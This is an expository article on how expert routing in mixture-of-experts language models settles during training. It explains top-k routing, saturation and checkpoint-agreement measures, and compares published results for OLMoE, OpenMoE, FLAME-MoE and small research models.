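# How expert routing forms and settles during the training of mixture-of-experts language models

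## How a mixture-of-experts layer chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text using only a fraction of its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the weights are in many parallel networks called experts. In each layer, a small learned component called the router picks the few experts that process the token. Many recent large models work this way, including Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025, *FLAME-MoE*).

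Training, not an engineer, determines which expert gets which text. It adjusts the router and the experts together, so this division forms while the experts are still learning what to do with the tokens they receive. How early the division settles, and what can still shift it later, affects both how people train these models and whether anyone can follow one expert's role through a training run.

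### The layer that the experts replace

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one vector for each token, called its hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each hidden state separately. The feed-forward network multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix that returns it to its original length. The layer adds the result to the hidden state and passes the sum on.

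Researchers call such a network dense because it uses every weight for every token. A dense layer with eight times the weights therefore needs eight times the arithmetic per token. A mixture-of-experts layer stores many feed-forward networks but runs only a few for each token, so it can have more weights without a proportional increase in arithmetic.

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, and compares it with a dense model that has the same number of active parameters, meaning the weights used for a given token. Both models have a hidden state of 2,048 numbers and use gated feed-forward networks with three weight matrices. The dense model's network expands the hidden state to 8,192 numbers, which takes about 50 million weights per layer. Each OLMoE expert expands it to only 1,024 numbers and has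 about 6.3 million weights. Eight experts run per token, which again makes about 50 million, but each layer stores 64 experts, or about 400 million weights. Over 16 layers, with attention and the vocabulary included, OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active. The router adds only 131,072 weights per layer.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained both models on 130 billion tokens, and the mixture model, which stores more weights, matched the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens. The speedup in clock time was smaller, roughly twofold, because handling the larger set of weights slowed training from 37,500 to 23,600 tokens per second per GPU. Kang and colleagues compared mixture and dense models at seven compute budgets, with the same compute for both. The mixture models had higher average accuracy at every budget, by 0.7 percentage points at the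 smallest and by more than 3 points at each of the three largest.

This advantage depends on a supply of fresh text. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, held active parameters and total training tokens fixed while shrinking the pool of distinct text, so the models trained on the same passages repeatedly. By 32 repetitions, the dense models outperformed the mixture-of-experts models. OLMoE went through its data about 1.3 times, far fewer than 32.

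### Scores, selection and the weighted sum

Write $x$ for the hidden state of one token and $n$ for the number of experts. The router is a single matrix $W$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives one score per expert:

$$z = Wx$$

Each score is a dot product, so it is high when the hidden state points in the direction of that expert's row. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

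$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

Top-k routing keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Only those experts run, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{Top-}k(z)} p_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, an ordinary small feed-forward network. In OLMoE the softmax runs over all 64 experts, so the weights of the eight selected experts sum to less than 1. Each layer has its own router and its own experts. OLMoE therefore selects experts 16 times for each token, once per layer, and expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next.

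A toy layer with four experts and $k = 2$ shows the steps. Let the hidden state be $x = (1, 2)$.

| Expert | Row of $W$ | Score $z$ | Softmax weight $p$ | In the top 2? | Expert output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.237 | yes | (0, 4) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.032 | no | never computed |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.644 | yes | (2, −1) |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | no | never computed |

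Experts 3 and 1 have the highest scores, and their weights add up to 0.881. The output is

$$y = 0.644 \cdot (2, -1) + 0.237 \cdot (0, 4) \approx (1.29,\ 0.30)$$

and the layer adds this to the hidden state, which becomes $(2.29, 2.30)$. A designer could instead take the softmax over the two winners only. Their weights would then be 0.731 and 0.269, and the selection would be the same.

As the scores change smoothly during training, the selection can change abruptly. Suppose an update to $W$ raises expert 4's score from 0 to 0.9. The weights of experts 1 and 3 shrink a little, but the token still goes to the same two experts. If the score rises to 1.1 instead, expert 4 replaces expert 1 and the output jumps, because a different network now supplies part of it. The gap between the lowest score in the top $k$ and the highest score outside it (1 − 0 = 1 before the update) measures how far the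 scores must move before the token changes experts. The scores can move because of changes in the router's weights or in the hidden state, which shifts whenever training alters the layers below.

### Which weights learn from a token

An expert outside the top $k$ does not affect the output for that token and receives no gradient from it. The gradient indicates how to change each weight to reduce the model's error, and it flows only through computations that took place. In the toy layer, the token therefore does not contribute to any update of experts 2 and 4. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make the same point about the layer in *OpenMoE*, an early open family of such models, where back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients, updates only the experts that ran.

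The router's weights are a partial exception. Because the softmax in these models covers all the experts, the scores of the losing experts sit in the denominator and do receive a gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's error with respect to the output $y$. For an expert $j$ outside the top $k$, differentiating the equations above gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = -\,p_j \,(g \cdot y)$$

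and for an expert $i$ inside it

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \,\big(g \cdot E_i(x) - g \cdot y\big)$$

where $L$ is the error. Take $g = (1, 0)$, which means that the error would fall if the first number of the output were smaller. The gradients on the scores of experts 1 to 4 are then −0.305, −0.041, 0.459 and −0.112. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the score of expert 3, which produced the unwanted 2, and raises the other three.

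The push on expert 1's score reflects what that expert computed for this token, but the push on expert 4's score does not, since $E_4(x)$ appears nowhere in the formula. Expert 4's score rises only because a higher score would shrink the contribution of the two experts that ran. The router therefore never gets a direct comparison from this token between the experts it used and the ones it left out. If the softmax covered only the selected experts, expert 4's score would not receive even this weak signal.

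An expert trains only on the tokens the router sends it. OLMoE processes about 4.2 million tokens in each training step. If the tokens spread evenly, each of the 64 experts in a layer receives one in eight of them, or around 520,000 per step. Without a load-balancing rule, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then do most of the learning, so nearly every training recipe adds a rule that pushes the token counts towards equality. The experts may start from random weights or as identical copies of a feed-forward network from an already trained dense model, a method known as sparse upcycling.

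### Variations between open models

Designs that share this equation can differ in how many experts they divide the layer into. Eight experts with two active allow 28 combinations per layer, while 64 experts with eight active allow more than 4.4 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues varied the number of experts while holding total and active parameters constant. At around 130 billion tokens, going from 8 experts with 1 active to 32 with 4 active improved two benchmark scores by roughly 10%, and going on to 64 with 8 active added only 1 to 2%. With eight active experts, a token can also change one and keep the other seven, so whether it uses the same experts becomes a matter of degree.

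Some designs keep part of the layer running for every token. In OpenMoE, a dense feed-forward network runs alongside the mixture in each mixture layer. FLAME-MoE, the model family of Kang and colleagues, has 64 experts per layer and activates 8 for each token. Two of the 8 are shared experts that always run, so the router chooses the other 6. The FLAME-MoE paper elsewhere describes the training as top-8 routing, so it is worth checking whether overlap figures for that family include the shared experts. The usual argument for shared experts is that they can absorb common knowledge and free the others to specialize. Muennighoff and colleagues got slightly worse results with one shared expert than with none, so OLMoE has none.

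A third difference is how the models handle too many tokens choosing the same expert. OpenMoE gives each expert a fixed capacity. Once an expert is full, later tokens skip it and continue with the output of the always-on network, so a token's highest-scoring expert does not always process it. OLMoE drops no tokens.

In expert-choice routing, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens instead of each token picking its experts, which guarantees an even load. Muennighoff and colleagues measured about 20% higher training speed with it but worse scores for the same number of tokens. It is also poorly suited to generating text one token at a time. OLMoE, OpenMoE and FLAME-MoE all use the token's scores to choose its experts.

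### Models with public checkpoints

Seeing when these choices form requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Most developers publish only the finished model, but checkpoints are also available for the three model families below.

| Model | Experts per layer | k | Mixture layers | Training tokens | Checkpoint spacing | Earliest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
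| OLMoE-1B-7B (September 2024) | 64 | 8 | 16 of 16 | 5.13 trillion | 5,000 steps, about 21 billion tokens | Step 5,000 if the spacing holds from the start, about 0.4% of the run |
| OpenMoE-8B/32E | 32 | 2 | 4 of 24 | 1.1 trillion | 200 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens, about 18% of the run |
| FLAME-MoE (seven models) | 64 | 8 (6 routed, 2 shared) | All but the first: 8 to 17, depending on the model | 4.4 to 23.1 billion | One tenth of the run | 10% of the run, about 0.4 to 2.3 billion tokens |

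Xue and colleagues report 24 layers for the OpenMoE model with public checkpoints and place a mixture layer at every sixth, so it has four mixture layers. Muennighoff and colleagues list OpenMoE with 32 layers in their comparison of models, but that is the depth of the larger 34-billion-parameter version. The OLMoE row describes the first release; a second version followed in January 2025, with a different data mix for the last 100 billion tokens.

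How closely a model family's checkpoints are spaced determines what we can learn from it. OLMoE has by far the most closely spaced, with about 240 from a single long run. Xue and colleagues kept only five for OpenMoE because storage was limited, and the first comes after nearly a fifth of training. FLAME-MoE has only ten per model, but it is the only family with the same design at several sizes, from 38 million to 1.7 billion active parameters.

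The checkpoints for OLMoE, OpenMoE and FLAME-MoE are too far apart to include any from warm-up, the start of training, when the learning rate (the size of each training update) climbs to its peak. Warm-up lasts 2,500 steps in OLMoE, 10,000 in OpenMoE and 1% of the run in FLAME-MoE. What the routers do during warm-up can only be inferred from later checkpoints.

"Early" also means different things in the three families. The first OLMoE checkpoint comes less than half a percent of the way through its run, but by then the model has trained on about 21 billion tokens, nearly as many as the largest FLAME-MoE model is trained on in its entire run. OLMoE's checkpoints therefore start earlier than FLAME-MoE's as a share of the run, but later in tokens.

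## What it means for routing to have settled, and how it is measured

To find out whether routing has settled, researchers run the same text through two checkpoints of one model and compare which experts each token goes to. They can compare a checkpoint with the final one or with an adjacent one, and they can compare all the selected experts, only the highest-scoring one, or the scores themselves. These choices can produce very different numbers for the same model.

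### Overlap with the final checkpoint

Router saturation is the share of a token's experts at one checkpoint that are also its experts at the end of training. Write $S_m^{(t)}$ for the set of $k$ experts that token $m$ uses in a given layer at checkpoint $t$, and $T$ for the final checkpoint. Over $N$ tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues define

$$\text{saturation}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \frac{|S_m^{(t)} \cap S_m^{(T)}|}{k}$$

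where the numerator counts the experts that appear in both sets. Setting $k = 1$ gives a stricter version, which checks only the expert with the highest score. Kang and colleagues use the same formula for each layer of FLAME-MoE and report it for the top 1, 2, 4 and 8 experts.

Routing that has nothing to do with the final routing still scores above zero. With 64 experts and eight active, two unrelated selections share $8 \times 8 / 64 = 1$ expert on average, so saturation by chance is 12.5%. For the top expert alone it is 1/64, or 1.6%. To correct a measured value $s$ for a chance level $c$, one can rescale it so that chance becomes 0 and perfect overlap stays at 1:

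$$s' = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

Take five tokens whose selections at an early checkpoint compare with their final ones as follows.

| Token | Experts shared, out of 8 | Same top expert? | Same eight experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | yes | yes |
| B | 6 | yes | no |
| C | 4 | no | no |
| D | 4 | no | no |
| E | 2 | no | no |
| **Average** | **4.8 (60%)** | **40%** | **20%** |

The top-8 saturation is 60%, or (0.60 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 54% after correcting for chance. Different routing patterns could produce this average. Saturation would be 60% if 54% of tokens already had their final eight experts and the rest were routed at random. It would also be 60% if 80% of tokens had exactly five of their final eight experts and the rest had four, even though no token would then have its final set.

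After 1% of OLMoE's pretraining, Muennighoff and colleagues measured a saturation of up to about 60% for the top eight experts, and concluded that the model "already uses the same 8 experts" for given text as it will at the end. But a 60% overlap means that 4.8 of the eight match on average, and only the most settled layers reached 60%. Later papers have broadened the claim. *Ban&Pick* (2025), for example, cites OLMoE and OpenMoE as evidence that routers converge much earlier than experts, but saturation measures only where tokens go, not how fast the experts' weights converge.

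The chance level of 12.5% assumes that tokens use all 64 experts equally. If a layer used only 40 experts on some text, all equally, two unrelated selections would overlap by 8/40, or 20%, and a saturation of 60% would be 50% after correcting for chance. Always-on experts raise the chance level further. If the top-8 figures for FLAME-MoE include its two shared experts, two unrelated selections would overlap by about 32%.

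### Agreement between neighbouring checkpoints

Saturation requires a finished run, and it has to reach 100% at the end because the last checkpoint overlaps perfectly with itself. Adjacent-checkpoint agreement avoids this by comparing each checkpoint with the one before it. Jha and colleagues record the top expert $e_m^{(t)}$ of each token and compute

$$\text{agreement}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[e_m^{(t)} = e_m^{(t-1)}\big]$$

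where the bracket counts 1 if the two experts are the same and 0 otherwise. They use a fixed batch of 16,384 held-out tokens of web text and average over layers.

Agreement between consecutive checkpoints measures how fast routing is changing, but even slow changes can add up. Consider two hypothetical models. In the first, each token has a 5% chance in every interval of moving to another expert, picked at random from the other 63. In the second, 90% of tokens never move, and the other 10% are so evenly balanced between two experts that each checkpoint picks one of them at random. Agreement is 95% in both models, but the changes add up over time only in the first.

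| | Every token drifts | 10% of tokens alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over one interval | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement with checkpoints five times further apart | 77% | 95% |
| Top-1 saturation 10 intervals before the end | 60% | 95% |
| Top-1 saturation 20 intervals before the end | 36% | 95% |

In the drifting model, routing never settles, yet agreement is high throughout and saturation climbs steadily towards 100%, so a rising saturation curve is weak evidence by itself. The evidence for early settling is a curve that rises steeply at the start and then flattens, because constant drift makes the curve steepest at the end. If 99% of tokens kept their expert between each pair of consecutive checkpoints and the rest moved at random, only about 10% would be with their first expert at the end of OLMoE's roughly 240 checkpoints.

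The table also shows why agreement values mean little without the spacing between checkpoints. Jha and colleagues saved checkpoints every 200 steps in most runs but every 1,000 in some, and they compare agreement only between runs with the same spacing. Within a run, agreement can rise towards the end of training simply because the falling learning rate makes weight updates smaller, so fewer selections change per interval.

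Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grouter*, apply a stricter test to neighbouring checkpoints, counting a token as stable only if its whole set of $k$ experts is identical in both. If each of a token's eight experts independently had a 95% chance of staying, only 66% of tokens would count as stable. If every token replaced exactly one of its eight experts, the overlap would be 87.5% but no token would count as stable. Xu and colleagues describe routing as highly unstable even after extensive training, and at least part of the apparent disagreement with the OLMoE result comes from the choice of measure.

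A token can be routed to its final experts at one checkpoint, to different experts at the next, and to its final experts again later, so neither saturation nor agreement establishes that an individual token has locked in. To find when it locked in, one would have to check every later checkpoint and find the last one at which its experts differed from the final set.

### Near-ties and mixing weights

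Overlap falls by the same amount whether the replaced expert scored well above the top-k cutoff or barely made it. With eight experts per token, if the eighth-highest score is 0.500 and the ninth is 0.499, a tiny change in either can swap the two experts and lower the token's overlap from 100% to 87.5%.

Near-ties also affect which expert ranks first. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, compared, on the same inputs, two versions of OLMoE fine-tuned with different routing rules. The versions differed more often in their top expert than in their set of eight, because two experts can swap first and second place without changing the set. Top-1 agreement can therefore be low even when the set is stable.

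Numerical noise can also change which expert is chosen when router scores are nearly equal. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in precision, low-level code and how work is split across processors as reasons why two software systems can compute different token probabilities from identical weights. It adds that routing decisions can be sensitive to small computational changes. A useful control is to run one checkpoint through both systems. Any disagreement between the two runs doesn't come from training, and it limits the agreement to expect when comparing checkpoints across those systems.

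The opposite problem is that the weights on the experts can change while the selection stays the same. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen even at 100% saturation. In the toy layer with scores 1, −1, 2 and 0, experts 3 and 1 win with weights 0.644 and 0.237, and the output is (1.29, 0.30). If training doubles every score, the same two experts win, but their weights become 0.865 and 0.117 and the output becomes (1.73, −0.40). The second number changes sign, but neither saturation nor agreement reflects the change.

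A weighted overlap deals with both problems. Rescale the weights of the selected experts so that they sum to 1, call them $q_i$, set $q_i = 0$ for the others, and compute

$$\text{weighted overlap} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\big(q_i^{(t)},\, q_i^{(T)}\big)$$

For the toy layer before and after the doubling, this measure is 0.731 + 0.119 = 0.85 instead of 1. A swap at the cutoff lowers it only by the weight that moved, so replacing an expert that has 4% of the weight lowers it by about 4 points instead of 12.5.

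Others compare the scores of all the experts, selected or not. Xu and colleagues use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two score vectors:

$$\cos\big(z^{(t)}, z^{(t')}\big) = \frac{z^{(t)} \cdot z^{(t')}}{\|z^{(t)}\|\,\|z^{(t')}\|}$$

Cosine similarity can mislead when applied to raw scores. Doubling every score leaves the similarity at exactly 1, although the output changes as above. Adding 10 to every score of the toy layer lowers the similarity to 0.50, although the softmax, and so the output, stays the same.

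Chai and colleagues compare the softmax weights $p$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids both errors:

$$\text{JS}(p, p') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p'_i \ln\frac{p'_i}{r_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{p_i + p'_i}{2}$$

It is 0 for identical weights and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Because it covers every expert, it can also detect changes among experts that never run.

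Even a real change of experts can leave the model's output unchanged. Jin and colleagues construct a case in which two sets of experts differ in one member, but the two differing experts have equal weights and produce the same output for that token. The layer's output is then identical, and only the gradients go to different experts. Measures of routing track which experts process a token, but a change of experts may matter a great deal or not at all.

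### Stability that comes from the token itself

Some overlap between checkpoints has little to do with context. If a router sends commas to much the same experts wherever they appear, their routing will overlap strongly between any two checkpoints that keep this pattern. If a fixed table assigned each token to an expert, with no learned routing, saturation would be 100% from the first step. Xu and colleagues criticize such tables because the same word should be able to use different experts in different contexts.

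To measure this habit, one can look at token types (entries in the model's vocabulary) instead of individual tokens. Let $N_v$ be how often type $v$ occurs in the test text, and $N_{v,i}^{(t)}$ how many of those occurrences go to expert $i$ at checkpoint $t$. The favourite expert of the type is

$$f_t(v) = \arg\max_i \frac{N_{v,i}^{(t)}}{N_v}$$

and its stability is the share of types for which $f_t(v) = f_T(v)$. The ratio is what Muennighoff and colleagues call vocabulary specialization. In their table of examples for one layer of OLMoE they leave out types with fewer than 10 occurrences, for which the ratio would be mostly noise.

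A token's favourite expert can stay the same while many of the token's occurrences move between experts. Expert 5 might receive 40% of the occurrences of "bank" at two checkpoints, but an entirely different 40% each time. The favourite can also change when routing barely does, for example if the top two experts' shares are 21% and 20%.

For each expert, Kang and colleagues take the two token types with the highest values of this ratio at the end of pretraining and trace those values back through earlier checkpoints. They find that the ratios trend upward during training, but some of that trend comes from choosing the tokens at the end. A ratio that only fluctuated would be more likely to be selected if its final value happened to be high, and its earlier values would then tend to be lower. Choosing the tokens at a middle checkpoint would be a fairer test, because the selection could not cause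 a further rise after that point.

The same idea gives a better baseline for saturation than random chance. The baseline is the overlap between a token's experts at checkpoint $t$ and the final experts of a different occurrence of the same token type. If this overlap is 50% and ordinary saturation is 60%, then 50 points come from the token type alone and only 10 depend on context.

### Entropy and load describe balance

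Several common routing statistics do not compare assignments at all. The load of an expert is its share of all the selections in a layer:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[i \in S_m\big]$$

Normalized routing entropy, $-\sum_i u_i \ln u_i / \ln n$, is 1 when all experts receive equal shares and falls towards 0 as routing concentrates on a few experts. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports 0.889 for one large model on Wikipedia text and calls the load well balanced. It also reports a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 for equal shares, of 0.581. A layer that used 40 of its 64 experts equally and never used the rest would have nearly the same normalized entropy, 0.887.

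If expert 5 handles all the nouns and expert 9 all the verbs, in equal numbers, and training exchanges their roles, every noun and verb changes experts but the load, the entropy and the Gini coefficient stay the same. In the models that Jha and colleagues trained, routing agreement also changed separately from load balance. Agreement rose as they repeated the training text more often, up to about 32 repetitions, while load imbalance followed no clear pattern.

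Comparing loads between checkpoints helps less than it might seem. Jin and colleagues use the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in load:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|u_i^{(t)} - u_i^{(t')}\big|$$

They apply it in reinforcement learning, between the copy of the model that writes a response and the copy that trains on it. Any selection that both checkpoints share contributes equally to both loads, so $d$ cannot exceed 1 minus the average top-k overlap. A large $d$ therefore means that many selections changed, but $d$ can be small even when few selections stayed the same. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) studies how individual neurons inside the experts change while routing barely moves, which it defines as at most 5% of the routing load shifting between experts. Far more than 5% of the tokens could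 have changed experts under this criterion.

"Entropy" can also mean the entropy of each token's softmax weights, averaged over tokens. It is low when the router puts most of each token's weight on one expert. In small four-expert models, *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) reports averages of at most 0.166, compared with $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for a router that weights all four experts equally. A router can combine low per-token entropy with nearly maximal load entropy by strongly favoring one expert for each token while spreading the tokens evenly across experts. Low per-token entropy makes near-ties between experts rarer, which should help routing stay stable, but measuring it at a single checkpoint doesn't show whether routing has changed between checkpoints.

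### Did the router move, or the hidden states?

The scores $z = Wx$ depend on both the router weights and the hidden state, so a change in either can send a token to different experts. Saturation alone therefore does not show whether the router's weights have stopped changing or whether they caused a token to change experts.

To separate the router's effect on expert selection from that of the hidden states, one can save the router matrix and the hidden states entering a layer at checkpoints $t$ and $t'$, then compute the top-k selection for all four combinations. Comparing the selections from $W_t x_t$ with those from $W_{t'} x_t$ shows how many change when only the router changes, and comparing them with those from $W_t x_{t'}$ shows the effect of the hidden states alone. Because of the top-k cutoff, the two effects need not add up to the total change. Chai and colleagues ran router-swap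 experiments to study why their training method improved scores, but they compared separately trained models, not successive checkpoints of one run.

Over long stretches of training, this calculation can give the wrong answer. In the toy layer, with $x = (1, 2)$, experts 1 and 3 win. If training exchanges the two coordinates in both the hidden state and every row of the router, the hidden state becomes $(2, 1)$, but the scores are unchanged and experts 1 and 3 still win. However, the old router with the new hidden state picks experts 1 and 4, and so does the new router with the old hidden state. Each swap makes the change in routing look large, although the routing has not changed.

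Real networks could drift in a similar way, with the router's weights changing as the layers below gradually change how they encode the same information. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints reduces the problem because less can change between them. For distant checkpoints, one can fit a matrix $M$ that maps the old hidden states onto the new ones as closely as possible, then compare $W_{t'}M$ with $W_t$. In the toy layer, $M$ swaps the two coordinates, and $W_{t'}M = W_t$.

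## How early routing settles in open pretraining runs

In the open runs, routing takes shape quickly and then keeps changing slowly. The published measurements, ordered below by how much text the models had processed, range from the first 200 steps of a small model to the end of OLMoE's 5.1-trillion-token run.

### The first few hundred steps

The earliest training checkpoints come from small mixture models that Jha and colleagues trained from scratch on OLMoE's data mix. The models have 80 million, 200 million or 1 billion active parameters, and each trained on 20 tokens per active parameter. The main 80-million-parameter model has eight layers with 64 experts each, activates four experts per token, and trained on 1.6 billion tokens. Its checkpoints are 200 steps apart, and agreement between neighbouring checkpoints is based on each token's top expert.

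Agreement between the random starting weights and step 200 was about 2%, roughly chance level with 64 experts, so the initial assignments were gone after 200 steps. Agreement between steps 200 and 400 was already 60%. Between steps 400 and 600 it was above 75% in every configuration of the 80-million model. It stayed above 90% throughout the second half of the run and ended above 95%.

In a run this short, agreement between neighbouring checkpoints limits how far routing can have drifted. If fewer than 10% of tokens change their top expert in each of the three intervals between steps 800 and 1,400, at least 70% have the same top expert at all four checkpoints.

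Step 400 is about 26% of the way through training for the 80-million-parameter models, which train on 1.6 billion tokens, or about 1,500 steps of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Jha and colleagues place step 400 at 10% of training, which fits the 200-million-parameter models, trained for about 3,800 steps.

The settings also include a warm-up of 2,000 steps, longer than the whole run of an 80-million model. If that warm-up applied to these models, their learning rate was still increasing when training stopped, so a falling learning rate could not explain the rise in agreement. It would also mean that routing can become fairly stable before warm-up ends.

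These models had learned very little, though. After 1.6 billion tokens, the 64-expert model's loss on held-out web text was 4.53, about as uncertain as an even guess among 93 tokens, and its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks stayed near chance. A router that settles this early may have to change again once the model learns more about context, and runs of this length are too short to show whether it does.

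Repeating the training text made routing slightly more stable. To repeat text 32 times within 1.6 billion tokens, Jha and colleagues cut the pool of distinct text to 50 million tokens, which a model gets through in about 48 steps. By step 600, the model with 32 repetitions had gone through its pool 12 times, while a model with two repetitions was still on its first pass. Yet their agreement curves rose together until then, so the early rise does not seem to depend on how varied the text is. After step 600, models with more repetition had higher agreement, up to 16 or 32 repetitions. Beyond that, routing became less stable again. Repetition affected agreement at the end of training more in the 200-million models than in the 80-million ones.

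Models with more experts also ended with slightly lower agreement, as one would expect when each token has more alternatives. The paper is inconsistent about expert size, linking larger experts to slightly higher agreement in one place and slightly lower agreement in another.

### The first 23 billion tokens

FLAME-MoE covers the next part of training. Its largest model trained for 11,029 steps on 23.1 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues compared the model's routing at ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the first at step 1,100 after 2.3 billion tokens, with its routing at the end.

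Overlap with the final assignments rose sharply within the first few thousand steps, and most layers were above 70% halfway through the run, after about 11.5 billion tokens. The shape of the early rise is based on only three checkpoints in the first 3,300 steps. A layer at 70% halfway through still has 30 points to gain. The results are consistent with a router that finds most of its final assignments early and revises a substantial minority later.

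In FLAME-MoE, Kang and colleagues found higher overlap for smaller values of k, and took this to mean that the router is most consistent about its most preferred experts. Chance cannot explain this pattern, since random routing gives a lower overlap for the top expert than for the top eight. In OLMoE the order is reversed, and the top expert settles more slowly than the set of eight.

One possible reason is that the router in FLAME-MoE chooses only six experts per token. If the top-8 figure includes the experts ranked seventh and eighth, then two of the eight never ran for that token, and training adjusts their scores only weakly. But overlap was also higher for the top expert than for the top four, so this is at most part of the explanation. The difference in run length may matter more, because in a run over 200 times longer, a token's eight experts have far more time to swap ranks while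 the set stays much the same.

Routing settled more slowly in the larger FLAME-MoE models, especially in their early layers. In the largest model, the top-1 overlap of layer 2 started notably lower than in smaller models, and more of the early layers lagged behind. Kang and colleagues suggest that larger models keep more room to refine their routing.

Models in this family differ in training length as well as size. The smallest trained on 4.4 billion tokens and the largest on 23.1 billion, so at the 10% checkpoint they had about 4 billion and 21 billion tokens left, respectively. The largest model had more training ahead in which its routing could change, so its overlap at 10% might have been lower even if size made no difference. Separating the two effects would require training models of different sizes on the same number of tokens.

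### From 21 billion tokens to five trillion

OLMoE's measurements begin roughly where FLAME-MoE's largest run ends. Muennighoff and colleagues recorded which experts each token used in a random 0.5% of the validation part of C4, a collection of web text. They did this at the end of pretraining and at four earlier checkpoints, which they label 1%, 10%, 20% and 40% of training.

The paper labels its first checkpoint as 1% of training, which is wrong or loosely rounded. It places that checkpoint at 5,000 steps or 20 billion tokens, and those two numbers agree, because each step processes about 4.2 million tokens. But the full run has 5.133 trillion tokens, or about 1.22 million steps, so 5,000 steps are 0.4% of it. A checkpoint at 1% would come after about 12,000 steps and 51 billion tokens. If the step count is right, as seems likely, routing reached its first measured level even earlier in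 the run than the paper claims.

The highest top-8 overlap of any layer was about 60% at that first checkpoint. It rose to about 80%, or an average of 6.4 of each token's eight experts, at 40% of training. The top expert settled more slowly than the full set of eight.

Corrected for chance, the two overlaps are 54% and 77%. We can estimate how fast routing was still changing after the first checkpoint by assuming that selections change randomly and independently, so that the corrected overlap between two checkpoints shrinks by a fixed fraction for each token of training between them.

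| Stretch of OLMoE's pretraining | Tokens | Corrected overlap across the stretch | Implied loss per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint to 40% | 2.0 trillion | 0.54 / 0.77 = 0.70 | about 16% |
| 40% to the end | 3.1 trillion | 0.77 | about 8% |

On these assumptions, routing kept changing, but at half the earlier rate. The calculation is crude because the 60% and 80% are the highest values among the 16 layers and may come from different layers. Some tokens may also alternate between nearly tied experts, which lowers the overlap without any lasting drift.

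Routing changed much faster at the start of training. Within the first 21 billion tokens, it went from an essentially arbitrary starting point to a corrected overlap of 54% with its final state. Over the next two trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many, the overlap rose by only another 23 points. This supports Muennighoff and colleagues' description of the saturation as early, but it was incomplete. Even in the layers with the highest overlap, about one in five of the selections made at 40% of training would be replaced by the end.

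### A change of data and objective midway

OLMoE's routing developed on a data mix that stayed much the same throughout training, while OpenMoE's went through an abrupt change. Xue and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter OpenMoE model for its first 780 billion tokens on a mix that was 52.25% code, using UL2, an objective in which the model either restores masked spans of text or continues a given passage. They then switched to ordinary next-token prediction and cut the share of code to 15%. (They give 20% in one passage, but the percentages in their data table add up to 15%.) The model's token-prediction accuracy dropped sharply at the switch, partly because both the new objective and the new text were harder.

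To find when routing became fixed, Xue and colleagues (2024) plotted the share of two common word pieces, "ed" and "an", that went to each of the 32 experts at several intermediate checkpoints. For each word piece, the plots from different checkpoints overlapped almost completely, including those from before and after the switch. They concluded that routing had become fixed very early, probably during warm-up or soon after. The later OLMoE analysis cites this result as prior evidence of early saturation.

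This is the only one of the four studies in which training changed abruptly partway through, which makes it a useful test, but the evidence is limited. It consists of plots for two token types in one of the model's four mixture layers, with no number for the overlap. Xue and colleagues had already shown that OpenMoE's router sends these types to a few fixed experts in almost any context, so a change in the surrounding text should affect them least. The plotted shares can also stay the same while individual occurrences move between experts.

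The idea that routing settles during warm-up is a guess, because OpenMoE's warm-up covered about 20 billion tokens and its first public checkpoint came at about 200 billion. OLMoE's first checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, gives some idea of how much routing may settle in that time, and the overlap there was at most 60%. The small models of Jha and colleagues fit the guess better, since their routing was already fairly stable while their learning rate was probably still rising.

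### Share of the run and number of tokens

The comparison between the runs comes out differently by share of the run and by number of tokens.

| Run | Point in training | Share of run | Tokens so far | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, 80M active | Step 400 | 26% | 0.4 billion | Top expert, with step 200 | 60% |
| Jha and colleagues, 80M active | End | 100% | 1.6 billion | Top expert, with 200 steps earlier | Over 95% |
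| FLAME-MoE, largest | Step 5,500 | 50% | 11.5 billion | Selected experts, with the end | Over 70% in most layers |
| OLMoE | Step 5,000 | 0.4% | 21 billion | Top 8, with the end | Up to about 60% |
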